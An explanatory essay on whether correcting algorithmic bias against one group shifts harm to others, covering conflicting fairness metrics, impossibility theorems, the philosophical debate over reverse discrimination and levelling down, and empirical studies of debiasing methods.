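# Whether reducing bias against one group creates bias against others, and how to check

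## How bias is measured and the ways a correction can move harm

Public agencies, employers and lenders use statistical models to help decide whom to investigate, interview or lend to, and some now also use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. People call such a system biased when it treats members of one social group worse than members of another. A *correction*, also called mitigation or debiasing, is any deliberate change meant to shrink a measured difference of this kind. A correction can work as intended and still leave someone else worse off, and some critics hold that protecting one group already discriminates against the rest. To assess either concern, one has to count which mistakes affect which people, and this can be done in more than one way.

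The groups in these disputes share a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age, religion or disability that law or social norms protect against unfair treatment. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, that such groups are often socially constructed and that people contest their boundaries. Every figure below therefore depends on someone's earlier decision about who belongs to which group.

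### Four ways to count the same mistakes

In an invented example, a model flags welfare applications for a check. Groups A and B have 100 applications each. In A, 40 applications warrant a check, and in B, 20 do, so the groups' *base rates* are 40% and 20%. The model flags 40 applications in A, 28 rightly and 12 wrongly. It flags 20 in B, 12 rightly and 8 wrongly.

| Measure | Question it answers | Group A | Group B | Worse for |
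|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of the group does the model flag? | 40 of 100 = 40% | 20 of 100 = 20% | A |
| False positive rate | Of those who do not warrant a check, what share does it flag? | 12 of 60 = 20% | 8 of 80 = 10% | A |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 12 of 100 = 12% | 8 of 100 = 8% | A |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 12 of 40 = 30% | 8 of 20 = 40% | B |

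All eight percentages are correct and describe the same model. Someone speaking for group A can say that the model is twice as likely to flag an innocent applicant from A as one from B. Someone speaking for B can answer that 40% of the model's flags in B are wrong, compared with 30% in A.

The measures give different results because they have different denominators, and each suits a different concern. The false positive rate measures a blameless applicant's risk of being flagged. The false discovery rate shows how far an investigator can rely on a flag. The false positive share shows how needless investigations are spread across whole communities, which is why the city of Amsterdam chose it for a real welfare model. The selection rate is more practical because it can be computed without knowing who truly warranted a check. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity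 and Equalized-Odds*, notes that error-rate measures need reliable data on true outcomes, which organisations do not always have, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted equal selection rates as their test.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate. It is 70% in A and 60% in B. The *true positive rate* is the share of warranted cases that the model catches, which is 28 of 40 in A (70%) and 12 of 20 in B (60%). This rate matters most when a flag brings help. If the same model were choosing pupils for free tutoring, the harm would be in missing those who needed it, and B would be worse off because the model would miss a larger share of them.

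### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In 2016, reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because when the two groups reoffend at different rates, a score whose high-risk labels are right equally often for both will have different error rates for each.

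The argument is short. Write p for a group's base rate. Wrong flags, as a share of the group, equal the false positive rate times (1 − p). Right flags equal the true positive rate times p. And the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − precision) ÷ precision, by the definition of precision. Putting the three together gives

false positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × true positive rate

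For group A that is 40/60 × 30/70 × 70% = 20%, and for group B it is 20/80 × 40/60 × 60% = 10%, as in the table.

The term p ÷ (1 − p) is about 0.67 for A and 0.25 for B, and nobody who tunes the model can touch it. So if precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ, here by a factor of about 2.7. One can choose where the inequality goes:

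- Give B the same 70% precision and 70% true positive rate as A, and B's false positive rate is 7.5% against A's 20%.
- Give B the same true positive rate (70%) and false positive rate (20%) as A, and the model flags 30 people in B, 16 of them wrongly. More than half of its flags in B are now mistakes.
- Hold precision at 70% in both groups and pull A's false positive rate down to 7.5%, and the model can catch only about 26% of the cases in A that warrant a check.

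Chouldechova worked through the same options on the COMPAS data, where the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Matching the two groups' false positive rates while keeping precision equal would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. For at least some uses, Chouldechova leaned towards letting precision differ between the groups.

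The conflict in the equation disappears if base rates are equal or if the model makes no wrong flags, which makes both sides zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a companion result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. It sets three conditions: a score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance in each group; people who have the property should get the same average score in each group; and so should people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to human caseworkers as well as computers. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) states the conflict more broadly, for equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same thing in each group. When base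 rates differ, no score that is informative but imperfect can satisfy any two of these exactly.

These theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once, so a critic can nearly always find some measure on which a given group comes off worse. But people often draw stronger conclusions than this from the theorems.

The impossibility results leave rough equality open. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, let false positive rates, false negative rates and precision differ by up to five percentage points between groups, and found many combinations that met all three limits when base rates were less than 20 points apart. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a method that adjusts a model's outputs to improve three formally incompatible criteria together, also by tolerating small violations. Kleinberg and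 colleagues had shown that the room for such compromises disappears as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

If the model in the invented table flagged only 17 people in A (12 correctly) and 9 in B (6 correctly), the true positive rate would be 30% in both groups, and precision and the false positive rate would each differ by less than five points. But the model would miss 70% of the cases it is meant to find. A better model could achieve similar balance while missing fewer. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search real data for a fair selection, so a model working from application forms might not find the selections they found. The 20-point figure is also no guarantee. On one Ukrainian school examination, with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, their search at 70% precision found no selection that worked.

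The theorems also allow a correction to improve one measure without worsening another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* goes too far in stating that reducing bias under one definition will always increase it under another. Suppose better records let the invented model drop four wrong flags in each group while keeping all the right ones. The gap in false positive rates narrows from 10 points to about 8, and the gap in false discovery rates from 10 to about 3. The other two gaps don't change, and nobody is worse off. The arithmetic only rules out every gap reaching zero together. The whack-a-mole pattern that Lighthouse Reports describes is typical of corrections that redistribute a model's mistakes without making it more accurate.

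The theorems also take base rates as given, but the recorded rates may be wrong. Chouldechova notes that American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so if they catch offenders from one group more readily, the "true outcomes" in the data are skewed. Base rates may also change in response to the decisions. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their conduct to the penalties for being flagged. An authority that also sets those penalties can then equalize the groups' base rates, which removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision. But it may have to attach different penalties to the same decision for different groups, which many people would call clearly unequal treatment.

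### Where corrections act

Engineers can try to correct bias in ordinary prediction models at three points. They can change the training data, for instance by giving some past cases more weight than others. They can change the training objective to penalize the model when its predictions reveal a person's group. Or they can leave the model unchanged and adjust its outputs, typically by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 describe methods that change the data, 212 the training and 56 the outputs, with some counted more than once.

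Changing outputs is the least popular of these among researchers, but it is often the only option for an organisation that bought its model from a vendor. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one widely available tool of this kind in eight evaluations, from bar examinations to farm loans. Where selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases, or 13 of 14 when ignoring groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. Where the gap had been under 5 points, it widened in 3 of 4 cases, though never by much more than two points. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest measuring the gap before deciding whether to correct it.

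Language models can be corrected at more points. Developers can filter or rebalance the text a model learns from, alter the training objective, or change how a finished model generates or rewrites its answers. They can also *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Users can add a warning against a particular bias to the *prompt*, the text that the model receives. This takes almost no effort, but *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) notes that responses are highly sensitive to wording.

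*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompting methods and four training methods on seven language models, and prompting did better overall. One test question describes an office shared by a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, then asks who is productive, without giving enough information to tell. An answer counts as bias-free if it declines to choose or names the wheelchair user, so a model that named the wheelchair user every time would score 100%. A prompt to reason step by step raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 47% to 92%, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model stopped guessing or began guessing the other way. Some of the fine-tuning even aimed at the opposite of the stereotype. For a sentence about a physicist, the preferred continuation described a young woman and the rejected one described an older white man.

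### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

When people say a correction "created bias against someone else", they can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Reversal* means that the group that was better off is now worse off on the same attribute. In the invented table, wrong flags would go from 12 in A and 8 in B to, say, 7 in A and 11 in B. Something like this happened in Amsterdam. After the welfare model was corrected for bias against applicants without Dutch nationality, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often in a live pilot.

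*Spillover* means that a correction for one attribute changes the disparity on another. Lighthouse Reports found that the same Amsterdam correction, which was aimed at nationality, widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. Spillover can also be beneficial. Xu and colleagues report that one kind of fine-tuning on a single type of bias also reduced other types.

A correction can also *harm a subgroup while improving the group's average*. For example, group A might be half men and half women, with six wrong flags among the men and six among the women. If a correction leaves the men with one and the women with seven, group A's total drops from 12 to 8, the same as group B's. An auditor who compares only A with B will report success, even though the women in A are worse off than before. Adding more measures to the audit does not fully solve this problem. Matsui Smola and Smola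 prove that no finite list of passed tests can certify that a model treats two differing groups alike on every possible test.

*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making one group worse off while no other group gains. Adding four needless flags in B would give both groups 12 without helping anyone in A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that any benefit from such a change can only be indirect. In one of Narla's lending tests, a model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. The correction brought that ratio to almost exactly one by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%. Part of the increase came from a change in how the tool sets its cut-offs, which Narla did not separate from the effect of the fairness constraint. Even so, anyone who checked only the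 ratio would have judged the correction a success.

Finally, a correction can *improve one measure and worsen another*. Suppose a stricter cut-off for group A leaves it with 22 correct flags and 6 wrong ones. Its false positive rate falls to 10%, the same as B's. Its false discovery rate also falls, from 30% to 21%, while B's stays at 40%, so the gap on that measure nearly doubles even though the model's decisions about people in B have not changed. A wider gap on some measure is a reason to check whether the correction has made anyone worse off, but in this case it has not done so for anyone in B.

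## The moral argument that protective corrections are reverse discrimination

Some critics would object to a correction even if it worked as intended, because it treats people differently based on their group, which is what they think was wrong with the original system. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 1970s, when preferences for women and minorities in hiring and university admissions became controversial in the United States. Supporters call such preferences *affirmative action*, a term that also covers milder steps such as wider advertising. Opponents call them *reverse discrimination*. Bengtson's *Affirmative Action without Competition* quotes the philosopher Sidney Hook's argument that hiring X means turning down Y, so an employer who hires X because of X's race or sex discriminates against Y.

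Applied to corrections, the argument has three premises:

1. It is wrong to disadvantage a person because of group membership.
2. A correction that uses group membership disadvantages some people because of it.
3. Good aims do not cancel that wrong.

Anyone who accepts all three premises must reject every correction that uses group membership, however well it works. The argument does not apply to corrections that do not use group membership, such as replacing a misleading question in an aptitude test. The philosopher Carl Cohen, in *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, defends all three premises but approves of advertising jobs and scholarships to groups that employers and colleges used to overlook.

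It is not always clear whether a policy counts as a racial preference. After a court barred the University of Texas from using race in admissions, the state began admitting the top tenth of every high school class. Cohen condemns this as disguised preference because legislators adopted it to maintain minority enrolment and it works only where schools are segregated in practice. By that standard, a model that engineers trained to equalise groups would be preferential even if it never received an applicant's race.

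The word "discrimination" can also make the argument look stronger than it is. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) treats it as an open question whether the word merely describes unequal treatment or already condemns it. Setting a separate cut-off score for each group is plainly discrimination in the descriptive sense, but a critic still has to show that it is wrong. If the word condemns, discrimination is wrong by definition, and the critic has to show that the correction is a case of it. A critic who switches between the two meanings can reach the conclusion without showing either.

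### When is it wrong to treat groups differently?

Cohen starts from the old principle that equals deserve equal treatment. He concludes that nobody may give a group special advantages for physical characteristics irrelevant to the award. He does not object to the state helping elderly or disabled people, since they may have special needs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* replies that relevance depends on what a policy is for. Age is relevant to a pension because society wants to keep people out of poverty when they can no longer work. Likewise, skin colour becomes relevant to recruitment if a country wants its institutions to be less uniformly white. By itself, this reply would also justify segregation, because segregationists had purposes too. It needs an account of which purposes are acceptable, and for this Cohen appeals to dignity, the idea that every person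 is owed equal respect from the community and its laws.

The case of Allan Bakke is the best-known test of whether losing a place through a correction violates someone's dignity. A California medical school rejected Bakke, who was white, in the 1970s while it reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities. The US Supreme Court ordered the school to admit him. Justice William Brennan, who would have upheld the programme, argued that segregation laws were wrong because they marked one race as inferior, and that nobody had marked Bakke as inferior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the school had reserved the 16 places for poor applicants, Bakke could have lost out in the same way, and nobody would have said that the school had denied him equal protection.

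The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin also defended affirmative action by arguing that it does not insult the people it excludes. *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* (2006) objects that this defence is not enough to show that the policy is just. That seems right, because a college could hand out places unfairly without insulting anyone.

Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, narrows the premise much further. He argues that, within a morality of individual rights, discrimination is wrong in itself only when it comes from unwarranted hostility towards a group or from beliefs about the group formed in a blameworthy way. He says this morality is not the one he would ultimately endorse. He imagines a doughnut shop owner who announces that he will hire on a whim and then passes over better applicants. Arneson thinks this violates nobody's rights, and concludes that the best-qualified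 person has no general right to the job. On this account, a correction made without hostility or prejudice is not wrong in itself, though its consequences might still make it wrong.

Defenders of corrections face a problem if they rely on this argument. A statistical model has no hostility, so the gap it produces need not be wrong in itself either, unless its developers were culpably careless about the beliefs they built into it. Arneson says that a policy's unequal effect on racial groups has no moral importance as such, and that harm to particular people is what matters. If segregated housing cuts Black children off from contacts that would help them, and nobody gains enough to make up for it, the state has good reason to step in, but it would have the same reason whatever the children's race.

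Many people will also resist one consequence of this account. Arneson imagines a society where nobody is prejudiced, but employers refuse to hire Black people for skilled work purely because refusing is profitable. None of these employers is a wrongful discriminator in his sense. He accepts this, and says that they wrong people by harming them unfairly. But if the harm can be that serious without any bad motive, then the motives behind a correction will not settle whether it wrongs anyone.

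### A hundred places

Suppose a college has 100 places and receives 600 applications from group A and 400 from group B. It admits the 100 people with the highest test scores, 70 from A and 30 from B, which gives selection rates of 11.7% and 7.5%. The college then lowers the cut-off for B and raises it for A, so that it admits 60 from A and 40 from B and both selection rates are 10%. Ten applicants from A lose places they would otherwise have had, and ten from B gain places.

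Averaged over group A, the loss looks small, since each applicant's chance has fallen by less than two percentage points. Cohen rejects this averaging. He imagines an admissions officer who lists the successful applicants without considering race, then makes a second list that considers it. Anyone who appears only on the first list loses a whole place, even if nobody ever learns their name.

Cohen is right about that, but he adds that most rejected white applicants may reasonably suppose that they would have got in with darker skin. The numbers here don't support this. The college rejects 540 members of A, and 530 of them would have been rejected without the correction too. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about 30 of the 540 would have got in if they had belonged to B, because B's cut-off is lower.

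Whether the college has wronged the ten depends on why the split was originally 70 to 30. If the test accurately predicts how well people will do, and everyone had a fair chance to prepare for it, then the correction takes places from ten people with a stronger claim and gives them to ten with a weaker one. That imposes an unearned disadvantage on the first ten, so the critics' argument fits this case well.

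Perhaps the examiners mark B's essays too harshly, and a correction changes the top hundred from 70 members of A and 30 of B to 60 and 40. If accurate marking would also have produced 60 and 40, the ten members of A who lose their places had them only because of the examiners' mistake. They did nothing wrong, but the correction takes away an advantage they never earned. If accurate marking would have produced 65 and 35, the correction goes too far, because only five of the ten places it moves were due to the mistake.

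A third possibility is that the marking is accurate but past injustice has left B with worse schools. Members of A are then better prepared, partly because they did not face the same obstacles, and people disagree about whether they earned this advantage at all.

In all these cases, the selection rates are 11.7% and 7.5% before the correction and 10% for both groups after it, so the rates alone cannot show whether the correction is just. Data on students' later performance would help. If members of B regularly outperform members of A who had the same test score, the test probably understates B's ability. But that comparison would not show whether the two groups had equal chances to learn.

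Even a score that predicts performance accurately may reflect other people's prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes an unprejudiced restaurant owner in a racist neighbourhood who wants to hire waiters who will bring customers back. A minority applicant is less "qualified" by that measure only because the customers are racist.

### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

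Much of the disagreement about unequal schooling comes from two ideas of equal opportunity. *Formal equality of opportunity* means that positions are open to everyone and nobody loses out through direct discrimination. Its meritocratic version also requires that the best-qualified applicant get the position. *Substantive equality of opportunity* requires in addition that people have a real chance to become qualified.

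The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference with a society that honours its warriors. At first, only rich families can supply them. A reform then formally opens the competition to everyone and selects by physical strength, but the rich still win every place because everyone else is too malnourished to compete. Under John Rawls's version of substantive equality, which he calls fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and willingness to use it would have the same prospects, whatever their social class.

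| Why A received 70 places | What the ten members of A lose | Formal (meritocratic) view | Substantive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate test, equal chances to prepare | A place they had the better claim to | Keep the original split | Keep the original split |
| Examiners mark B too harshly | A place they owed to a mistake | Correct the marks | Correct the marks |
| Accurate test, unequal schooling | A place they won with a head start | Keep the original split | Remedy the inequality, perhaps at admission |

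The last row is marked "perhaps" because substantive equality gives a reason to object to unequal schooling but does not show that admissions is the right place to fix it. The college can observe only the abilities people have already developed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a tall and athletic person who has never played basketball is hardly the best-qualified candidate for the team. In Williams's society, feeding poor children would produce more strong warriors, while relaxing the strength test would not, and might harm the people who depend on the warriors. But better food comes too late for applicants who are already adults. Some philosophers therefore hold that choosing the best qualified is appropriate only when everyone has had a comparable chance to qualify.

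Arneson rejects Rawls's principle as too meritocratic, so even people who care about disadvantage need not accept it as the standard.

### Who pays and who benefits

The ten members of A may never have discriminated against anyone. This objection goes back to the earliest replies to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who in 1973 defended preferential hiring as a way of making amends to women and Black Americans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that the costs fall on young white men, who are among the people least likely to be responsible for past exclusion.

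Defenders usually reply that innocence does not entitle someone to a place. James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they did not face the obstacles that Black applicants did. Michel Rosenfeld later added that a plan that precisely offsets the effects of racism and sexism deprives white men only of an undeserved increase in their prospects.

This reply is convincing when the examiners have made a mistake, since a person can be blameless and still have no claim to a place that came from someone else's low marks. It is less convincing for unequal schooling, because of Rosenfeld's word "precisely". George Sher pointed out that a preference meant to offset unfair advantages has to fit the different backgrounds of the people competing. The correction in the example doesn't, because it removes the ten members of A who had only just got in,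 whether their schools were excellent or terrible. Those with the most expensive preparation may well be too high on the list to be affected. Rachels accepted that reverse discrimination might be unjust to some white applicants, but argued that doing nothing would be unjust to Black applicants.

One objection to the compensation argument is that the people who benefit may not be the people who were injured. Cohen agrees that people deserve redress for injuries they suffered because of their race, but he insists that the redress is for the injury and should go to anyone who suffered it. Race is a poor guide to who did. He cites Richmond, Virginia, which set aside 30% of its city contracts for minority-owned firms to make up for past discrimination. Firms owned by Aleuts, an Indigenous people of Alaska, were eligible, although Richmond is unlikely to have mistreated many of them.

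Cohen also argues that preferences tend to reach the best-off members of a disadvantaged group, because those with the worst schooling seldom apply to law or medical school. In the example, too, the ten people who gain places ranked 31st to 40th among B's 400 applicants, so they are probably not the ones bad schools hurt most, and anyone who gave up before applying gets nothing. Christopher Edley, who ran President Clinton's review of affirmative action, recalled that his team kept returning to the similar question of whether a college should prefer the Black son of a successful neurosurgeon to the white son of a coal miner.

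The preference is hard to defend as compensation. The college could instead consider each applicant's schooling or family circumstances, which Cohen would allow if it did so for applicants of every colour.

But the objection has little force against a correction for biased marking. If examiners have taken five points off the surgeon's son because he is Black, he should get them back, however rich his father is. The objection also doesn't address defences based on future effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, American courts first ordered workplace preferences to change employers that would otherwise have kept discriminating. If hiring the surgeon's son helps change such an employer, it does not matter whether he deserves a reward.

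### Can good aims justify the cost?

Cohen thinks that no benefit could justify racial preferences. He argues that even if strong evidence showed that racially segregated classrooms improved learning, most people would still refuse to segregate schools. This suggests that good results cannot excuse some kinds of racial classification.

The example is powerful, but it doesn't show that corrections belong in the same category. In Brennan's view, segregation was wrong because it marked people as inferior. That reasoning would rule out the classrooms but not necessarily the medical school's programme. So the premise about good aims depends on the premise that disadvantaging people by group is always wrong, because if a particular correction doesn't wrong the people who lose by it, its aims have no wrong to cancel.

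Alan Goldman defended a position between the two. He argued that rational people choosing rules for their society would want jobs to go to the most competent people, partly because this gives everyone an equal opportunity to succeed through useful work. But where opportunities are already unequal, applying this rule may compound the injustice. He therefore accepted short-run departures from the rule if they make opportunities more equal, so that it can be applied fairly in future. Thomas Nagel argued more modestly, in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), that justice does not require preferences, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is itself unjust.

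Goldman's defence applies only if the correction makes opportunities more equal, which can be hard to establish. Preferences can change who is admitted. Dworkin reports in *Affirmative Action* that the University of Texas law school enrolled 31 Black students in 1996 and only four the next year, after a court had struck down its admissions programme.

The claim that preferences benefit the people admitted is more controversial. Richard Sander estimated in 2004 that American law schools would produce more Black lawyers without preferences, because preferences placed many students at schools where they got low grades and then failed the bar examination. Other researchers disputed his methods. William Bowen and Derek Bok had found that, at the selective colleges they studied, students at every level of entry credentials were more likely to graduate if they attended a better college. The Stanford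 Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the dispute persists partly because universities are unwilling to release their data. Anyone who defends a correction by its results needs the same kind of evidence, and has a reason to withdraw the correction if it does not produce those results.

### Scarce places and goods that everyone can have

All of this assumes that one person's gain is another's loss. Bengtson calls a good *competitive* when improving one person's chance of getting it reduces someone else's, and points out that many important goods are not competitive. If a parole board makes it easier for Black prisoners to get early release, white prisoners' chances need not fall. The same is true of protection against wrongful conviction, and of jobs in a profession that cannot fill its vacancies.

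When a good is not scarce, as with release from prison, it is much harder to argue that the correction disadvantages anyone. A white prisoner could still reasonably complain of unequal treatment, because the board would have released him if he were Black. Bengtson answers that the same complaint arises over scarce goods, where someone also loses out, so the overall objection is weaker when nobody does. He accepts that treating two prisoners differently by race might cause resentment, but doubts that it would cause more than reserving seats in parliament does.

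Scarcity also varies in degree. If an understaffed parole board hears more Black prisoners' cases sooner, it might hear white prisoners' cases later. In a 1978 exchange with Dworkin, W. Paul Vogt observed that medical school places were very scarce and almost guaranteed a high income, whereas undergraduate places were plentiful and their rewards uncertain. Losing an undergraduate place to a preference is a much smaller loss.

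Sometimes the people running a system decide how scarce the good is. The invented welfare model in the previous section flagged 60 applications for a check. If the agency insists on 60 checks, it has to check someone else for each person it spares, perhaps someone from the other group. If it accepts fewer checks, it can drop a mistaken flag without checking someone else instead.

The college could do something similar by adding places. With 17 new places, it could admit 47 members of B, matching A's original selection rate of 11.7%, and all 70 members of A could keep their places. A critic could still say that members of A should have been able to compete for the new places, and on test scores alone they would probably have won most of them. If there is no money for more places, the college can equalise the rates only by moving places from A to B or by levelling down, which means leaving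 some of A's places empty.

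## Equality reached by making some people worse off

If the college in the previous section levelled down, it would admit 45 members of A instead of 70, so 25 people would lose their places and nobody would gain one. Few people would recommend this to a college, but it is harder to notice in software, where an engineer may see only that the gap between two groups has closed.

Suppose a screening test finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A hospital could equalise these rates by randomly withholding two of every nine positive results in group A, which would lower group A's rate to 70%. For every 1,000 cancers in each group, the hospital would then miss 300 in A instead of 100, and would still miss 300 in B.

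### Is there anything good about levelling down?

Most people would call the hospital's decision wrong. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked more narrowly whether equality of this kind is good in any way at all. He questioned the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that removing an inequality is always an improvement in one way, however it happens. If a natural disaster destroyed everything extra that the better-off owned and helped nobody, that would be good in one way. So would blinding everyone who can see, even though the blind would gain nothing. Many people object that this is absurd, and Parfit called this objection the Levelling Down Objection.

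Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can reply that levelling down is wrong all things considered. Parfit agreed that they can say this, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about whether levelling down is good in any way. Parfit (2012) adds that we should reject a moral theory that is implausible about which facts count for or against an outcome, even if its overall verdicts are sensible.

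In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection. One way is to deny that an outcome must be better for someone to be better in some way. For example, many people think it is in one way good for a murderer to go to prison, even if that benefits nobody.

Other egalitarians hold that inequality is unjust rather than bad in itself. They can say that patients in B have a claim to be raised to A's level, but not to have the hospital lower A to theirs. Parfit accepted that this avoids the objection. However, these egalitarians may have no grounds to object to an inequality that nobody caused, such as when a tumour is naturally harder to see in one group.

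Parfit also described an alternative called the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compared the worse-off to people at high altitude, who would struggle to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a hospital may have a strong reason to find more cancers in a badly-off group but no reason to miss more in another.

### How software levels down

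A typical screening model gives each patient a score, and the hospital follows up anyone above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more cancers and causes more false alarms. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two standards for such models. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate in both groups:

Pr(flag | cancer, group A) = Pr(flag | cancer, group B)

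*Equalised odds* requires this and also the same false positive rate:

Pr(flag | no cancer, group A) = Pr(flag | no cancer, group B)

The hospital can always meet the equal opportunity standard with one fixed cut-off for each group. It could lower B's cut-off until the test finds 90% of cancers in B, as it does in A, though this would cause more false alarms in B. It could also meet the standard by raising A's cut-off until the test finds only 70% of cancers in A, as it does in B.

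Equalised odds is more likely to force a loss. Suppose that at a false positive rate of 10%, the test can find at most 90% of cancers in A and 70% in B. If the hospital wants to keep that false positive rate, it has to lower A's detection rate to 70%. Raising A's cut-off wouldn't work, because that would lower A's false positive rate too. The hospital would have to make some of A's results worse on purpose. For example, it could follow the test for 75% of A's patients and flag one in ten of the rest at random. Hardt and colleagues showed that, in general, a model that satisfies equalised odds can do no better at each false positive rate than it does for the group it serves worst.

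They saw this as an advantage, because a developer who wants an accurate model then has a reason to collect better data on the worst-served group. This could well work for a lender, which loses money on bad predictions. In the hospital, though, patients in A bear most of the harm until the developer responds.

Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that software often makes the better-off group worse off unnecessarily. A requirement of equal rates doesn't specify the common rate, so flagging everyone or no one would satisfy it. In practice, engineers choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the prediction was uncertain, so engineers can close a gap with the least loss of accuracy by changing uncertain decisions in both groups, in favour of the worse-off and against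 the better-off. Helping only the worse-off group would mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions.

In tests of two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit data, the worse-off group's results improved and the better-off group's declined each time. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down if the loss to one group was not needed for the gain to the other. Their definition is broader than the one used here because it includes cases where one group gains.

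They also showed that at least some of the loss was avoidable. On the income data, they raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the men's rate without changing the men's rate, though this reduced accuracy more. They could do this because a model, unlike a college with a fixed number of places, can label any number of people as high earners.

They accept that levelling down can sometimes be justified as temporary pressure. Officials in Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage to hasten equal access. A developer might similarly lower a model's accuracy for a company's most valuable customers, so that the company has to fix the model before selling it. But for a cancer test already in use, levelling down would mean missing tumours in group A to put pressure on somebody else.

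### How often it happens

The clearest evidence of levelling down comes from image recognition. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. None of the published methods it examined measured error rates on data kept out of training, so the models may simply have become worse, without anyone having selected a fairer one.

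*FAIR_XAI* (2026) reports an extreme case in two models that assess people for depression. At both settings tried, one fairness method made both models predict "not depressed" for everyone. This reduced the gap in error rates between groups to zero, but the models no longer identified anyone with depression. Accuracy was still 69.6% because that share of the sample was not depressed.

Results are better for tabular data, such as loan application records. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight corrections on 32 prediction tasks each, or 256 cases in all. The tasks predicted favourable outcomes, such as good credit, so a higher true positive rate meant that more of the people who deserved a favourable outcome got one. The disadvantaged group's rate rose significantly in 142 cases and fell in 11. The advantaged group's rate rose in 19 and fell in 130. Chen and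 colleagues conclude that these corrections are zero-sum, with one group gaining at the other's expense, and do not level down.

That conclusion is stronger than their counts support, because they counted each group separately. In 114 cases the disadvantaged group did not gain significantly, and the advantaged group may have lost in many of these. The counts for each method imply that the advantaged group's true positive rate fell while the other group's did not rise in at least 8 cases, and possibly as many as 100. At least 5 of the 8 come from a method that equalises error rates by adjusting a model's outputs, as one would expect from Hardt and colleagues' argument. On average, that method lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate by about 4 percentage points and raised the disadvantaged group's by about 2.5.

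Chen and colleagues also tried applying the best recent method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group still gained, and the advantaged group kept its results. The share of people receiving a favourable prediction was only about one percentage point higher than when they corrected both groups. An organisation that can make slightly more favourable decisions may therefore not need to take any away from the advantaged group.

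In two studies from 2026, corrections did not reliably improve fairness. *FairSelect* (2026) tested corrections on clinical and synthetic data. Only a minority of runs with a single correction improved fairness, and many made no difference or widened gaps between subgroups. Some combinations of corrections narrowed gaps without making predictions worse. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections on a system that identifies struggling students, using records from a public college in Ontario. The corrections shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Two of the implementations favoured groups that were already better off, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged.

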